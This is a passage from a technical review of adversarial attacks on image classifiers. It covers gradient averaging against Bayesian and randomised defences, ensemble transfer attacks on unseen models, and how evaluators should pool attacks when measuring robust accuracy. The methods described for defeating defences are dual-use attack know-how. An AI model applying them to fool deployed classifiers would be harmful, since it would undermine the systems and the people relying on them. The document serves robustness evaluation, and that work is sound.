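A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. To classify an image, it samples many networks from that distribution and averages their predictions. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued that averaging over these networks makes the attacker's gradient vanish.

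The theorem assumes unlimited data, very large networks and a prior that favours no particular weights. Under these assumptions, every sampled network fits the data perfectly, so its loss is constant along the surface on which real images lie and its gradient is perpendicular to that surface. For almost every image, each network with gradient v has a counterpart that fits the data equally well and has gradient −v. The two networks are equally probable, so their gradients cancel on average.

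*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extends the result by proving that, under further assumptions, the expected gradient vanishes even when gradient attacks work on every sampled network.

The cancellation resembles the opposed pair in Dbouk and Shanbhag's proof, but what it implies about robustness depends on how the defence uses the networks. If the defence picks one network of the pair at random, an attacker can fool it half the time. If it averages their predicted probabilities, the correct class always keeps a mean probability above one half, because one classifier becomes more confident as the other goes wrong. The gradient could therefore vanish whether or not the defence is robust. The theorem covers only points on the surface of real images, and PGD leaves that surface as soon as it starts from a random point.

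Experiments by Carbone and colleagues gave reason for caution. The researchers trained networks by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples the distribution closely, or by variational inference, a faster approximation. They then attacked 500 images per dataset, using gradients averaged over 250 sampled networks and a budget of 0.1 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and training | Random noise | PGD |
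|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Handwritten digits, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Clothing images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Clothing images, variational inference | 74.4% | 91.6% |

Random noise lowered accuracy more than PGD did in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that vanishing gradients protect the network, but the same result is also a standard sign of obfuscated gradients.

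Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code and found three problems:

- It averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss on their mean prediction.
- Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images.
- It applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, twice.

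After corrections, accuracy on handwritten digits under 40-step PGD fell from the published 97.0% to 2.19% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference. Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but not the theorem.

The collapse does not show how much damage the averaging error did by itself, because the re-test fixed all three problems together and used 40 steps instead of 15. Overflow alone could have stopped the attack wherever it produced a zero gradient. The two groups also use different budgets, with Feng and colleagues allowing 0.3 in their own tests on handwritten digits.

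Averaging the loss gradients goes wrong because it gives the most weight to networks that are already wrong. Suppose there are two classes and three sampled networks give the correct class probabilities p of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01. The mean is 0.54, so the prediction is still right. Averaging the loss gradients weights the networks' score gradients in proportion to 1 − p, or 0.2, 0.2 and 0.99, so the third network gets most of the weight. Attacking the mean prediction weights them in proportion to p(1 − p), or 0.16, 0.16 and 0.01, which concentrates the attack on the two networks that can still change the answer.

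Using too few draws is also a mistake. Feng and colleagues re-tested a regularised Bayesian network whose original evaluation took each gradient from a single randomly drawn network. Attacking the mean prediction with standard settings lowered its accuracy from 11.38% to 4.22% at a budget of 0.16.

They then trained their own Bayesian networks and attacked the mean prediction of ten sampled networks at each step. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, three kinds of Bayesian ResNet-18 kept between 4.2% and 5.3% accuracy, about the same as the 4.7% of an ordinary ResNet-18, so the expected cancellation gave no visible protection.

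### Randomness in "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence gives the network several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with fresh noise and random changes such as shifts in colour and contrast. It then combines the predictions of many layers with CrossMax, the rule that Zhang and colleagues replaced with a plain mean in their attack.

They first plotted the loss around an image and found it full of sharp spikes. Freezing the random choices removed most of the spikes. Averaging over draws also smoothed the large-scale shape of the loss but left small spikes.

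They also tested whether the original evaluation's attack was strong enough. They retrained the defence's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

Their own attack began with 500 steps of plain PGD, which already beat AutoAttack. They attribute this to the number of steps, which helps average out the randomness. After they replaced CrossMax, adding EOT lowered accuracy from 32.6% to 27.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.2% to 19.5% on CIFAR-100. Replacing CrossMax with averaging over layers had a much larger effect than this first use of averaging over draws.

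The final, stronger version used up to 100 draws, more steps and a margin loss. Zhang and colleagues made these changes together, so the contribution of the extra draws is unclear. In a separate test on 32 CIFAR-10 images, using enough draws was crucial, but using more than 100 brought no consistent improvement.

Many evaluators skip images that the model misclassifies before any attack, but a random defence may classify such an image correctly on its next run. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked every image and averaged the results over ten runs.

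An earlier version of their attack ran in several stages and mistakenly measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output, so the total could grow to ten times the permitted budget. In the corrected evaluation, one program saves the attacked images and a separate program tests them against the original images and the unmodified defence.

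## Does averaging gradients help an attack transfer to models the attacker cannot see?

Averaging gradients has helped transfer attacks on image classifiers much more than it has helped most white-box attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters an image using one or more surrogate models whose weights they have, then tries it on a target model whose weights and gradients they lack. The altered image fools the target only if it exploits a weakness the target shares with the surrogates, and averaging gradients is a good way to find such a weakness.

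Transfer studies usually report the success rate, the share of images that the target model misclassifies. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose.

### Why unseen models favour averaging

Suppose that each network's input gradient is the sum of a part c that all networks share and a part dₖ that belongs to network k alone:

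gₖ = c + dₖ

Let every gradient have length 1, let the private parts be at right angles to c and to one another, and let s be the squared length of c. Averaging the gradients of K surrogates keeps c intact and shrinks the private parts, which point in unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the averaged gradient it is

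√(s + (1 − s)/K) with each surrogate's own gradient, and

s / √(s + (1 − s)/K) with an unseen network's gradient.

With s = 0.05, these formulas give:

| Surrogates | Similarity to a surrogate's gradient | Similarity to an unseen network's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A white-box attacker targeting network 1 wants both the shared part of the gradient, c, and the part private to that network, d₁, so averaging hurts the attack by removing most of d₁. The same removal helps a transfer attacker, who has no use for d₁. The gain levels off as surrogates are added because averaging over them can remove their private parts but can't supply the target's.

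Gradients from different real models are also nearly at right angles to each other. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the cosine similarities between their gradients were close to zero.

### Averaging over models

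The same study introduced an attack on several models at once. The targeted version minimises

−log( (1/K) Σₖ pₖ(x) )

where pₖ(x) is the probability that model k gives to the attacker's chosen class. At each of 100 steps, the researchers computed a separate update for each model with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients, and added the sum of the updates to the image.

Researchers attacked four of five networks together and tested the images on the fifth, repeating this for each network. The untargeted attack fooled the unseen network on 94% to 100% of 100 images. Attacking only the best single surrogate for each unseen network fooled it on 81% to 95%, even with larger perturbations. Averaging did better on four of the unseen networks and tied on GoogLeNet.

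Averaging helped targeted attacks more. Images made for a single network received the attacker's chosen label from another network at most 4% of the time. With four surrogates, the rate rose to between 11% and 46%. The averaged attack used larger perturbations in this comparison, but enlarging the perturbations in the single-network attack had not helped. With only one gradient step, averaging gave no improvement in targeted transfer.

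Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared three ways of combining models in an attack, by averaging their losses, their predicted probabilities or their logits (the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities). The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images after ten steps with a budget of 16/255. Each average uses the three networks other than the target.

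| Unseen target | Best single surrogate | Mean loss | Mean probability | Mean logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37.8% | 63.1% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Inception-v4 | 22.8% | 50.2% | 52.4% | 61.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 24.7% | 45.9% | 46.9% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 22.8% | 40.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |

Every averaged attack beat the best single-surrogate attack by at least 17 points. The averaged attacks computed three gradients per step instead of one, but a single-surrogate attacker could not have closed the gap by taking more steps, because Dong and colleagues found that extra steps of the plain attack made its images transfer less well.

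Averaging logits probably works best because it applies the same factor to every model, so none is ignored, although a model with larger logits still has more influence. As in attacks on Bayesian networks, averaging losses gives more weight to models the attack has already fooled, while averaging probabilities gives little weight to models that are confidently right or confidently wrong.

The method that works best on known models does not always work best on unseen ones. When ResNet-152 was held out, averaging probabilities fooled the three known models slightly more often than averaging logits did (99.9% against 99.6%), but it fooled ResNet-152 less often.

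### Averaging over steps and nearby images

An attacker with only one surrogate can average its gradients over the steps of the attack. The momentum method of Dong and colleagues keeps a running total m:

mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and dividing by it stops a few large gradients from dominating m. The decay factor μ controls how quickly the weight on old gradients shrinks. At μ = 1, which worked best, m is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

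Momentum raised the success rate of adversarial images made on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. The success rate on Inception-v3 itself was 100.0% with and without momentum.

Dong and colleagues argue that the steadier direction helps the attack escape local maxima peculiar to the surrogate. They also suggest that momentum may help by making the perturbation larger. Each of the ten steps moves a colour value by a tenth of the budget, so the value reaches the edge of its range only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. Momentum makes this more likely, so the image moves further within the same ℓ∞ limit. This would explain why a one-step attack, which moves almost every value by the full budget, transferred better than the plain ten-step attack (28.2% against 22.8%).

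Variance tuning adds an average over nearby images. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, define

V(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(x + rᵢ) − ∇L(x)

where each rᵢ is a random shift of up to 1.5 times the attack's budget at every colour value. The method then replaces the gradient in the momentum rule with

∇L(xₜ) + V(xₜ₋₁)

Wang and He use V from the previous step. If V came from the current image, the two ∇L(xₜ) terms would cancel and leave the plain average over the neighbours. The calculation resembles averaging over a random defence's draws, except that the attacker supplies the randomness.

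With 20 neighbours per step, the success rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 43.6% with momentum alone to 71.7%. Using more neighbours raised it further, but only slowly. On the known Inception-v3, both attacks succeeded on every image.

Both studies tested how well momentum attacks transfer between the same two networks, with the same budget, number of steps and decay factor, yet one reports 48.8% and the other 43.6%. Each study drew its own set of 1,000 images, so a gap of a few points between papers is weak evidence of which method is better.

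### Correcting for disagreement between models

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, argue that a plain average of very different gradients can lead the attack to a poor local maximum. Their method, SVRE, first computes the average gradient ḡ over all surrogates at the current image xₜ. It then makes a series of trial steps on a copy of the image, x̃, each using one randomly chosen surrogate k:

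g̃ = ∇Lₖ(x̃) − (∇Lₖ(xₜ) − ḡ)

The bracketed term is surrogate k's gradient at the starting image xₜ minus the average gradient ḡ there. Subtracting it removes most of what is specific to that surrogate, as long as the copy x̃ stays close to xₜ. At the first trial step, x̃ = xₜ, so the result is ḡ. After the trial steps, the attack returns to xₜ and takes one real step along the sum of the corrected gradients.

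On four ordinary networks, each held out in turn, SVRE raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 79.0% without momentum and from 84.1% to 93.6% with momentum. With four surrogates and 16 trial steps, SVRE needs 36 gradients per real step, nine times as many as the plain average. The plain attack still had a lower success rate when given the same total number of gradients, and its success rate fell slowly as it took more steps.

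That test rules out extra computation as the whole explanation, but it does not show that correcting for disagreement caused the gain. The trial steps also collect gradients at many nearby images, as variance tuning does, and this could explain the gain too. A version that took the same trial steps but used the plain average at each one would separate the two effects.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, look for a "common weakness", a point close to a good adversarial example for every surrogate where each surrogate's loss is also fairly flat. Flatness matters because the target's loss surface will be shifted slightly from the surrogates', and a small shift costs little on flat ground. Each iteration of their common-weakness attack, or CWA, works as follows:

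1. Compute the combined gradient of all the surrogates, and move the image slightly backwards, towards a correct classification.
2. Visit the surrogates one after another, taking a small step along each one's normalised gradient at the point reached so far.
3. Add the total movement to a momentum term, and take the real step along its signs.

The backward move in the first step favours flat regions. Visiting the surrogates in turn favours places where their gradients agree. To see why, take two surrogates with gradients g₁ and g₂ and matrices of second derivatives H₁ and H₂. After a small step βg₁, the second surrogate's gradient is approximately g₂ + βH₂g₁. Averaged over both orders of visiting, the total movement is proportional to

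g₁ + g₂ + (β/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂)

The last bracket is the gradient of the dot product g₁·g₂, so the attack raises both losses and moves towards images where the two gradients point the same way. A plain average at a single point has no such term. If the gradients are normalised, the attack tends to reduce the angle between them instead of increasing their dot product.

Chen and colleagues used six surrogates, four with ordinary training and two with adversarial training, and tested the images on 31 models. Visiting the surrogates in sequence, with no other change to the momentum attack, raised success on a vision transformer by nearly 30 points. They explain that in a plain average, the other surrogates outweigh the one that resembles the target. On the strongest defended models, CWA with momentum beat momentum with averaged logits by 30%. Each CWA iteration takes twice as much computation, but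 five iterations still did better than the competing attacks at any number of iterations they tried. Several of the 31 targets wrap a defence around a ResNet-50, an architecture also among the surrogates, so those targets were partly familiar to the attacker.

### Which gains survive a common benchmark?

Many papers on transfer attacks compare a new method with weak or outdated ones. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) addressed this by running more than 30 attacks in one framework. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review over a hundred attacks and test each category under shared settings. They generate the adversarial images on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and test them on 12 other models, five of them defended. Their published averages include the ResNet-50,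 so the last column below gives averages for the 12 unseen models only.

| Attack | Known ResNet-50 | Mean of 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 48.8% |
| PGN | 98.7% | 68.2% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| DeCoWA | 92.6% | 72.9% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 90.4% |

Momentum and variance tuning both still improve transfer substantially. PGN and MEF are newer attacks that search for flat regions of the loss. DeCoWA takes gradients on elastically deformed copies of the image, and OPS combines many random transformations with random perturbations.

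Of the 21 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark that are newer than variance tuning, ten scored lower on average. Some of these ten also average gradients over several points, so averaging alone does not guarantee good transfer. Wang and colleagues blame the uneven progress on unfair comparisons in the original papers. Their benchmark gives every attack ten steps but does not equalise the number of gradients per step, so it ranks the methods as published rather than by efficiency.

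The gains are much smaller against adversarially trained models than the averages suggest. On the benchmark's adversarially trained model, the success rate rose only from 39.7% with the plain ten-step attack to 41.9% with variance tuning and 47.6% with MEF. Many of these successes may be images the model would have misclassified without any attack, since the success rate counts every wrong answer.

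### How success grows with more surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, increased the number of surrogates from one to 64. They ran targeted attacks on 100 images with a budget of 8/255, using CWA with an added random transformation of the image's frequencies. For ordinary classifiers as targets, the success rate followed

success rate = α log K + C

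where K is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the target and the chosen label. Each doubling therefore adds about the same number of points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 gains no more than going from one to two. The fit is approximate. The reported squared errors imply typical deviations of five or six percentage points, and success varied widely with the choice of surrogates when K was small.

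The line must flatten as success nears 100%. Untargeted attacks reach 100% so easily that the researchers had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to see any steady growth. Defended targets also became easier to fool as K, the number of surrogates, rose. With many surrogates, all given ordinary training, success improved by more than 30% against the diffusion purifier DiffPure and by more than 20% against adversarially trained models.

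The logarithmic pattern appeared with CWA and SVRE but not with a plain average. With momentum alone, success still rose as surrogates were added but stayed lower. Liu and colleagues found that the average gradient shrinks towards zero as K grows, and they conclude that conflicts between models stall the attack. Shrinkage alone should not stall it, because the momentum method normalises each gradient and then steps along the signs. In the simple model of shared and private parts, the average gradient also shrinks, but its direction improves. A plain average would stall only if the shared part were so weak that leftover private parts determined most of the signs.

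Adding dissimilar surrogates can make these conflicts worse. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) divides the transfer error into vulnerability and diversity terms and finds a trade-off between them. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports that the gradients of convolutional networks and vision transformers point in very different directions, partly because the networks attend to different areas of the image. Its attack merges gradients from the areas each network attends to with gradients from the areas it ignores, and beat two recent ensemble attacks by averages of 15.0% and 9.6%.

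The attacker may not need every surrogate at every step. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), a standard momentum attack on four surrogates had an average success rate of 45.2%, took 5.4 minutes and used 18.4 GB of memory. A version that selected fewer surrogates at a time reached 44.4% in 3.1 minutes with 11.2 GB. Momentum carries gradients over from earlier steps, so the attack can still combine gradients from all the surrogates over time.

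### The same attack on known and unseen models

Several of these studies tested one change to an attack on both the surrogates and unseen models:

| Change to the attack | Success on known models | Success on unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, Dong and colleagues | 100.0% → 100.0% | 22.8% → 48.8% |
| Variance tuning, Wang and He | 100.0% → 100.0% | 43.6% → 71.7% |
| SVRE without momentum, Xiong and colleagues | 99.9% → 99.6% | 22.4% → 34.1% |
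| Four models instead of one, targeted, 2016 study by Liu and colleagues | 100% → 63–99% | 0–4% → 11–46% |

The unseen models in the SVRE row had adversarial training, which is why its figures are lower than those for the ordinary networks.

The first three rows cannot show whether averaging would help a white-box attacker, because the plain attack already succeeded on nearly every image. In the fourth row, an attack on one network always produced the chosen label on that network, but an attack on four at once failed on up to 37% of images for some of the networks, despite its larger perturbations.

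Other results in the 2026 benchmark also show that success on a known model poorly predicts transfer. Going from one step to ten doubled the success rate on the known ResNet-50 but lowered it on unseen models. DeCoWA fooled the ResNet-50 on 92.6% of images and an unseen VGG-16 on 98.7%. A surrogate's robustness does not reliably predict transfer either. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, then used selected representatives as surrogates against the other defended models. For nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its images transferred was between −0.5 and 0.5.

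A white-box test is fair only if the single-point attack often fails to fool the target model. Adversarially trained equilibrium models meet that condition, and averaging gradients over solver states weakened the attack on DEQ-Large's final readout.

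## How should an evaluator combine several points of attack?

Attacks from different points leave different accuracies, and an evaluator who wants a single figure for the model has four main options:

- Average the gradients at every step and run one attack.
- Run a separate attack from each point and report the lowest accuracy.
- Run the separate attacks and count an input as robust only if every one of them fails on it. This is the per-input worst case.
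- Run one attack on a weighted sum of objectives, shifting weight towards the ones that still resist. This is min-max weighting.

### Lowest accuracy or per-input worst case?

Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on ten images that the model normally classifies correctly:

| Attack | Images fooled | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the final state | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| Gradient at the third state | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 60% |
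| Averaged gradient | 1, 3, 6, 8 | 60% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 8 | 20% |

The lowest accuracy under any single attack is 50%, but the model classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under all three attacks, so the per-input worst-case accuracy is 20%. The averaged attack is weaker than the final-state attack, but it is the only one that fools the model on image 8, so without it the worst-case accuracy would be 30%.

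The 20% is the better estimate of robust accuracy, because the evaluator already has a perturbation that fools the model for eight of the ten images. The 50% applies to an attacker who must choose one method in advance and use it on every image. A white-box attacker can instead try each altered image on a private copy of the model and keep one that succeeds.

The gap between the two figures depends on how many of the same inputs the attacks break. Two attacks that each leave 55% accuracy could together give a per-input worst-case accuracy anywhere from 10% to 55%.

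Pooling attacks input by input often lowers accuracy only slightly more than the strongest single attack does. Croce and colleagues tested a defence that adjusts each image before classifying it. They used two attacks, one on the underlying classifier and the other on a shortened version of the defence. With three classifiers, the stronger attack left 61.1%, 59.6% and 45.8% accuracy, and pooling the two attacks lowered this to 61.0%, 59.2% and 45.2%. On a larger version of the SODEF defence, pooling a transfer attack with AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 65.02% to 64.20%.

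Pooling helps more when the attacks work differently. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an ensemble of networks trained to disagree, and PGD stopped improving once accuracy fell to 10%. Repeating it three times from random starts lowered accuracy to 7%. They then added an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it on the remaining images lowered it to 0%. Against another ensemble, they also kept any successful image that PGD passed through, even if its last image failed. This takes almost no extra computation.

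When combining attacks from several points, an evaluator must select results by whether the model's output is wrong. The max-average attack on multi-exit networks instead selects the candidate with the highest mean loss, so it can discard one that succeeded.

Pooling also counts a randomised defence's chance errors as successful attacks. If the defence errs on 10% of runs regardless of the attack, ten useless attacks together will appear to fool it on 65% of the images. The evaluator should choose one altered image per input and then test it on fresh random draws.

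### Which rule did the equilibrium-model studies use?

For each readout, Yang and colleagues took the lowest accuracy under any single attack, then reported the readout for which this accuracy was highest. This order is right for a defender who commits to a readout before the attacker responds.

Their follow-up used the same rule for its search over 144 single-point attacks. Yang and colleagues then took the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack accuracies as the overall result. AutoAttack pools its component attacks input by input, but the researchers did not pool its successes with PGD's, or pool the 144 PGD attacks with one another. Doing so would have required no new attacks, only a record of the images on which each attack succeeded. Their published robust accuracies are therefore looser upper bounds than necessary.

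### Weighting the objectives that still resist

A plain sum of classification losses tends to give the most influence to states that the attack has already fooled. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, proposed a method that does the opposite. Let Fᵢ(δ) be a loss that is high while objective i still resists the perturbation δ. With K objectives, the attack solves

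min over δ, max over w: Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(δ) − (γ/2) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

where the weights wᵢ are never negative and add up to one. The attack alternates between one PGD step on the image and one small update of the weights. If the losses stayed fixed, the weights would settle at

wᵢ = 1/K + (Fᵢ − F̄)/γ

where F̄ is the mean loss, as long as none of these values is negative. For two objectives with losses of 0.2 and 1.0 and γ = 3, the weights are 0.37 and 0.63. A very large γ gives the plain average, and a γ near zero puts all the weight on the most resistant objective.

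Wang and colleagues tested the method on four classifiers of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.2 on pixel values from 0 to 1. The first four columns show each classifier's accuracy, and the last shows how many images fooled all four.

| Weights | A | B | C | D | Fooled all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.05% | 0.07% | 41.10% | 35.03% | 48.17% |
| Min-max | 2.47% | 0.37% | 7.39% | 5.81% | 90.16% |

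With equal weights, much of the budget went to classifiers A and B, which were easy to fool. Min-max weighting did about a point worse on A and less than a point worse on B, but around 30 points better on each of the others. Both attacks compute four gradients per step, so the comparison is fair. On CIFAR-10 the relative improvement was smaller, averaging 17.48% across several distance measures.

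Succeeding on every objective is a different goal from succeeding on as many as possible. In another experiment, the researchers looked for a single perturbation that would work on ten CIFAR-10 images at once. With equal weights, the perturbations fooled a VGG-16 network on 85.86% of the individual images, but on all ten images in only 22.40% of the groups. Min-max weights lowered the first figure to 79.07% and raised the second to 30.80%. If one objective is impossible to beat within the budget, min-max weighting wastes effort on it. ARC is a better fit for a randomised ensemble, because the attacker wants to fool as many classifiers as possible and ARC checks expected accuracy directly.

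Min-max weighting is of little use against an equilibrium model with a fixed readout, since the attacker has only one prediction to change. It would suit attacks on a defender who can choose the readout after seeing the attack. The DEQ-Large results from Yang and colleagues roughly indicate how well equal weights work against such a defender. The defender would keep 51.90% accuracy against the unrolled final-state attack by choosing the early readout, and 51.52% against the averaged attack by choosing the final readout. Averaging is the best of the reported PGD attacks in this setting, but only by 0.38 points. The researchers did not try unequal weights, which might do better.

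### Giving each attack the same computation

Averaging n gradients can take up to n times as much computation per step as using one. The single-point attack should therefore get the same total amount of computation, as extra steps or restarts.

The exact ratio depends on the gradient estimate. On DEQ-Large the solver applies the layer eight times, and an unrolled gradient at each state needs about five forward and five backward passes. A single-point step takes 18 passes, and a step that averages over all eight states takes 88, because the states share one solver run. If every pass takes the same amount of compute, ten averaged steps use as much as about 49 single-point steps.

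Yang and colleagues gave both kinds of attack ten steps. This favours averaging when gradients are unrolled, so the finding that averaging did worse on the final and early readouts still holds. Its 1.90-point advantage on the averaged readout is less certain.

The simultaneous adjoint allows a fairer comparison, because an attacker who already runs it can sum the gradients with almost no extra computation. Averaging was again the weaker attack on the final readout (54.91% accuracy against 49.81% for the final-state attack) and on the early readout (42.76% against 39.19% for the intermediate attack). It was stronger on the averaged readout (49.47% against 51.52%), so extra computation is unlikely to fully explain why averaging succeeds there.

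That success has another weakness, which is that the averaged readout never faced an intermediate-state attack chosen to defeat it. The researchers chose their intermediate-state gradient by how much it damaged the early readout, then used the same gradient against the other two readouts. A full search might find an intermediate-state attack that lowers the averaged readout's accuracy below 47.12%, its accuracy under the averaged attack.

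The comparison can also be unfair if one attack has poor settings. Tramèr and colleagues broke an ensemble whose original evaluation had used ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26% with no extra computation. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. If an averaged attack had beaten the original ten-step attack by 20 points, that would not have been evidence that averaging helps.

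Few published comparisons equalise computation:

| Comparison | Equal computation? |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, averaged and single unrolled gradients | No, equal steps only |
| Yang and colleagues, averaged and final-state adjoint gradients | Approximately |
| Popovic and colleagues, 25 random draws and one | No, equal steps and restarts only |
| Wang and colleagues, min-max and equal weights | Yes |

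Among the transfer attacks, Xiong and colleagues also tested the plain average with the same total number of gradients as their own method.

Croce and colleagues attacked a defence that repeatedly adjusts an image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. Their attack averaged the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final one. With 1,000 steps, it reduced accuracy to 3.7%, compared with the 51.02% originally reported. They expected averaging to help by pushing all the intermediate images towards misclassification. However, they do not report an equally long attack using only the final image, so the result shows that the defence is weak but not how much averaging contributed.

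### Switching between losses

An attacker can also combine objectives one after another, which costs no more per step than using one. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, did this with the two losses in AutoAttack's version of PGD. One is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The other is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

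DLR = −(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves DLR unchanged, so large scores cannot make its gradient vanish as they can with cross-entropy. The new attack uses cross-entropy briefly at first, then DLR for the rest. A refined version adds a few steps that push the image away from an unlikely class. The table shows robust accuracy and running time for two WideResNet-28-10 classifiers.

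| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Time | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 70.28% | 272 s | 37.43% | 648 s |
| DLR only | 68.23% | 276 s | 32.52% | 647 s |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s | 36.45% | 648 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s | 31.44% | 648 s |
| Refined version | 67.44% | 275 s | 31.40% | 648 s |
| Targeted attacks on several classes | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 31.28% | 3,294 s |

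The refined version came within 0.15 points of the targeted attacks, taking about a seventh of the time on CIFAR-10 and a fifth on Tiny-ImageNet. The order of the losses matters, since switching from DLR to cross-entropy was weaker than using DLR throughout.

These results also show that pooling similar attacks can add little. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the DLR-only and targeted attacks together left accuracy at 67.27%, only 0.02 percentage points lower than the targeted attacks alone.

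Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not compare their attack with MOS-Attack, a 2025 method that optimises several losses at once. They also did not test iterative models, but an attacker could switch between solver states in the same way, perhaps starting with an early state's gradient and finishing with the readout's.

### A procedure for iterative models

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack on the whole defence and adding complexity only when that fails. They also recommend a consistent loss, one for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. The sum of losses over solver states is not consistent for a model that answers from one state, because the sum can rise while that state still gives the correct answer.

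An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a majority vote of three networks by averaging their predicted probabilities, even though fooling two networks would have been enough. This reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they did not need a better loss. An evaluator can therefore try averaging without a theoretical justification, but should not treat the failure of an averaged attack as evidence of robustness.

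Croce and colleagues studied nine defences that do extra optimisation at test time and found that the most effective attack varied by defence. Four of the nine lost more than half of their reported robust accuracy. None of the five that used an already robust classifier improved on it. They advise comparing such a defence with its underlying classifier, using transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks.

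Together with the equilibrium-model results, this advice suggests the following procedure:

1. Check that the solver converges on both clean and attacked images. Then check that the attack converges, by trying several step sizes and adding steps until accuracy stops falling.
2. Match the gradient to the readout. For an early or averaged readout, backpropagate through the recorded solver iterations if memory allows, and include any changes that the defence makes to the input.
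3. Sweep the single points separately for each readout, with more than one kind of gradient estimate.
4. Add an averaged attack, and give the best single-point attacks the same computation.
5. Run a gradient-free attack on the same readout.
6. Test the altered images made for each readout on all the others, including images that failed against their original target.

The evaluator should then pool all the results input by input for each readout.

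In the second step, the attack that best suits an averaged readout does not always average the gradients. On the 50-iteration model of Yang and colleagues, the final-state attack reduced the averaged readout's accuracy to 39.18%, while the better of two averaged attacks reduced it only to 45.06%. Most of the 50 states probably lie close to the final one, so their mean is nearly the final state.

The second step also matters for the follow-up study's input-adjusting defence, because the unrolled gradients leave out the defence's changes to the input. Yang and colleagues cited advice from Croce and colleagues as a reason not to approximate the defence's gradient, but that advice concerned a purifier whose gradient Croce and colleagues could compute directly. They backpropagated through it and reduced its accuracy from a reported 69.71% to 33.7%.

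The third step is necessary because the best gradient is hard to predict. DEQ-Large's early readout uses the third state, but the strongest attack on it came from unrolling the first state by one iteration. Yang and colleagues suggest that a perturbation aimed at the first state needs time to build up as the solver runs. The attack's strength also depends on how the gradient is estimated. Against the same early readout, an attack on the final state left 54.90% accuracy with the simultaneous adjoint and 45.29% with a variant of SHINE.

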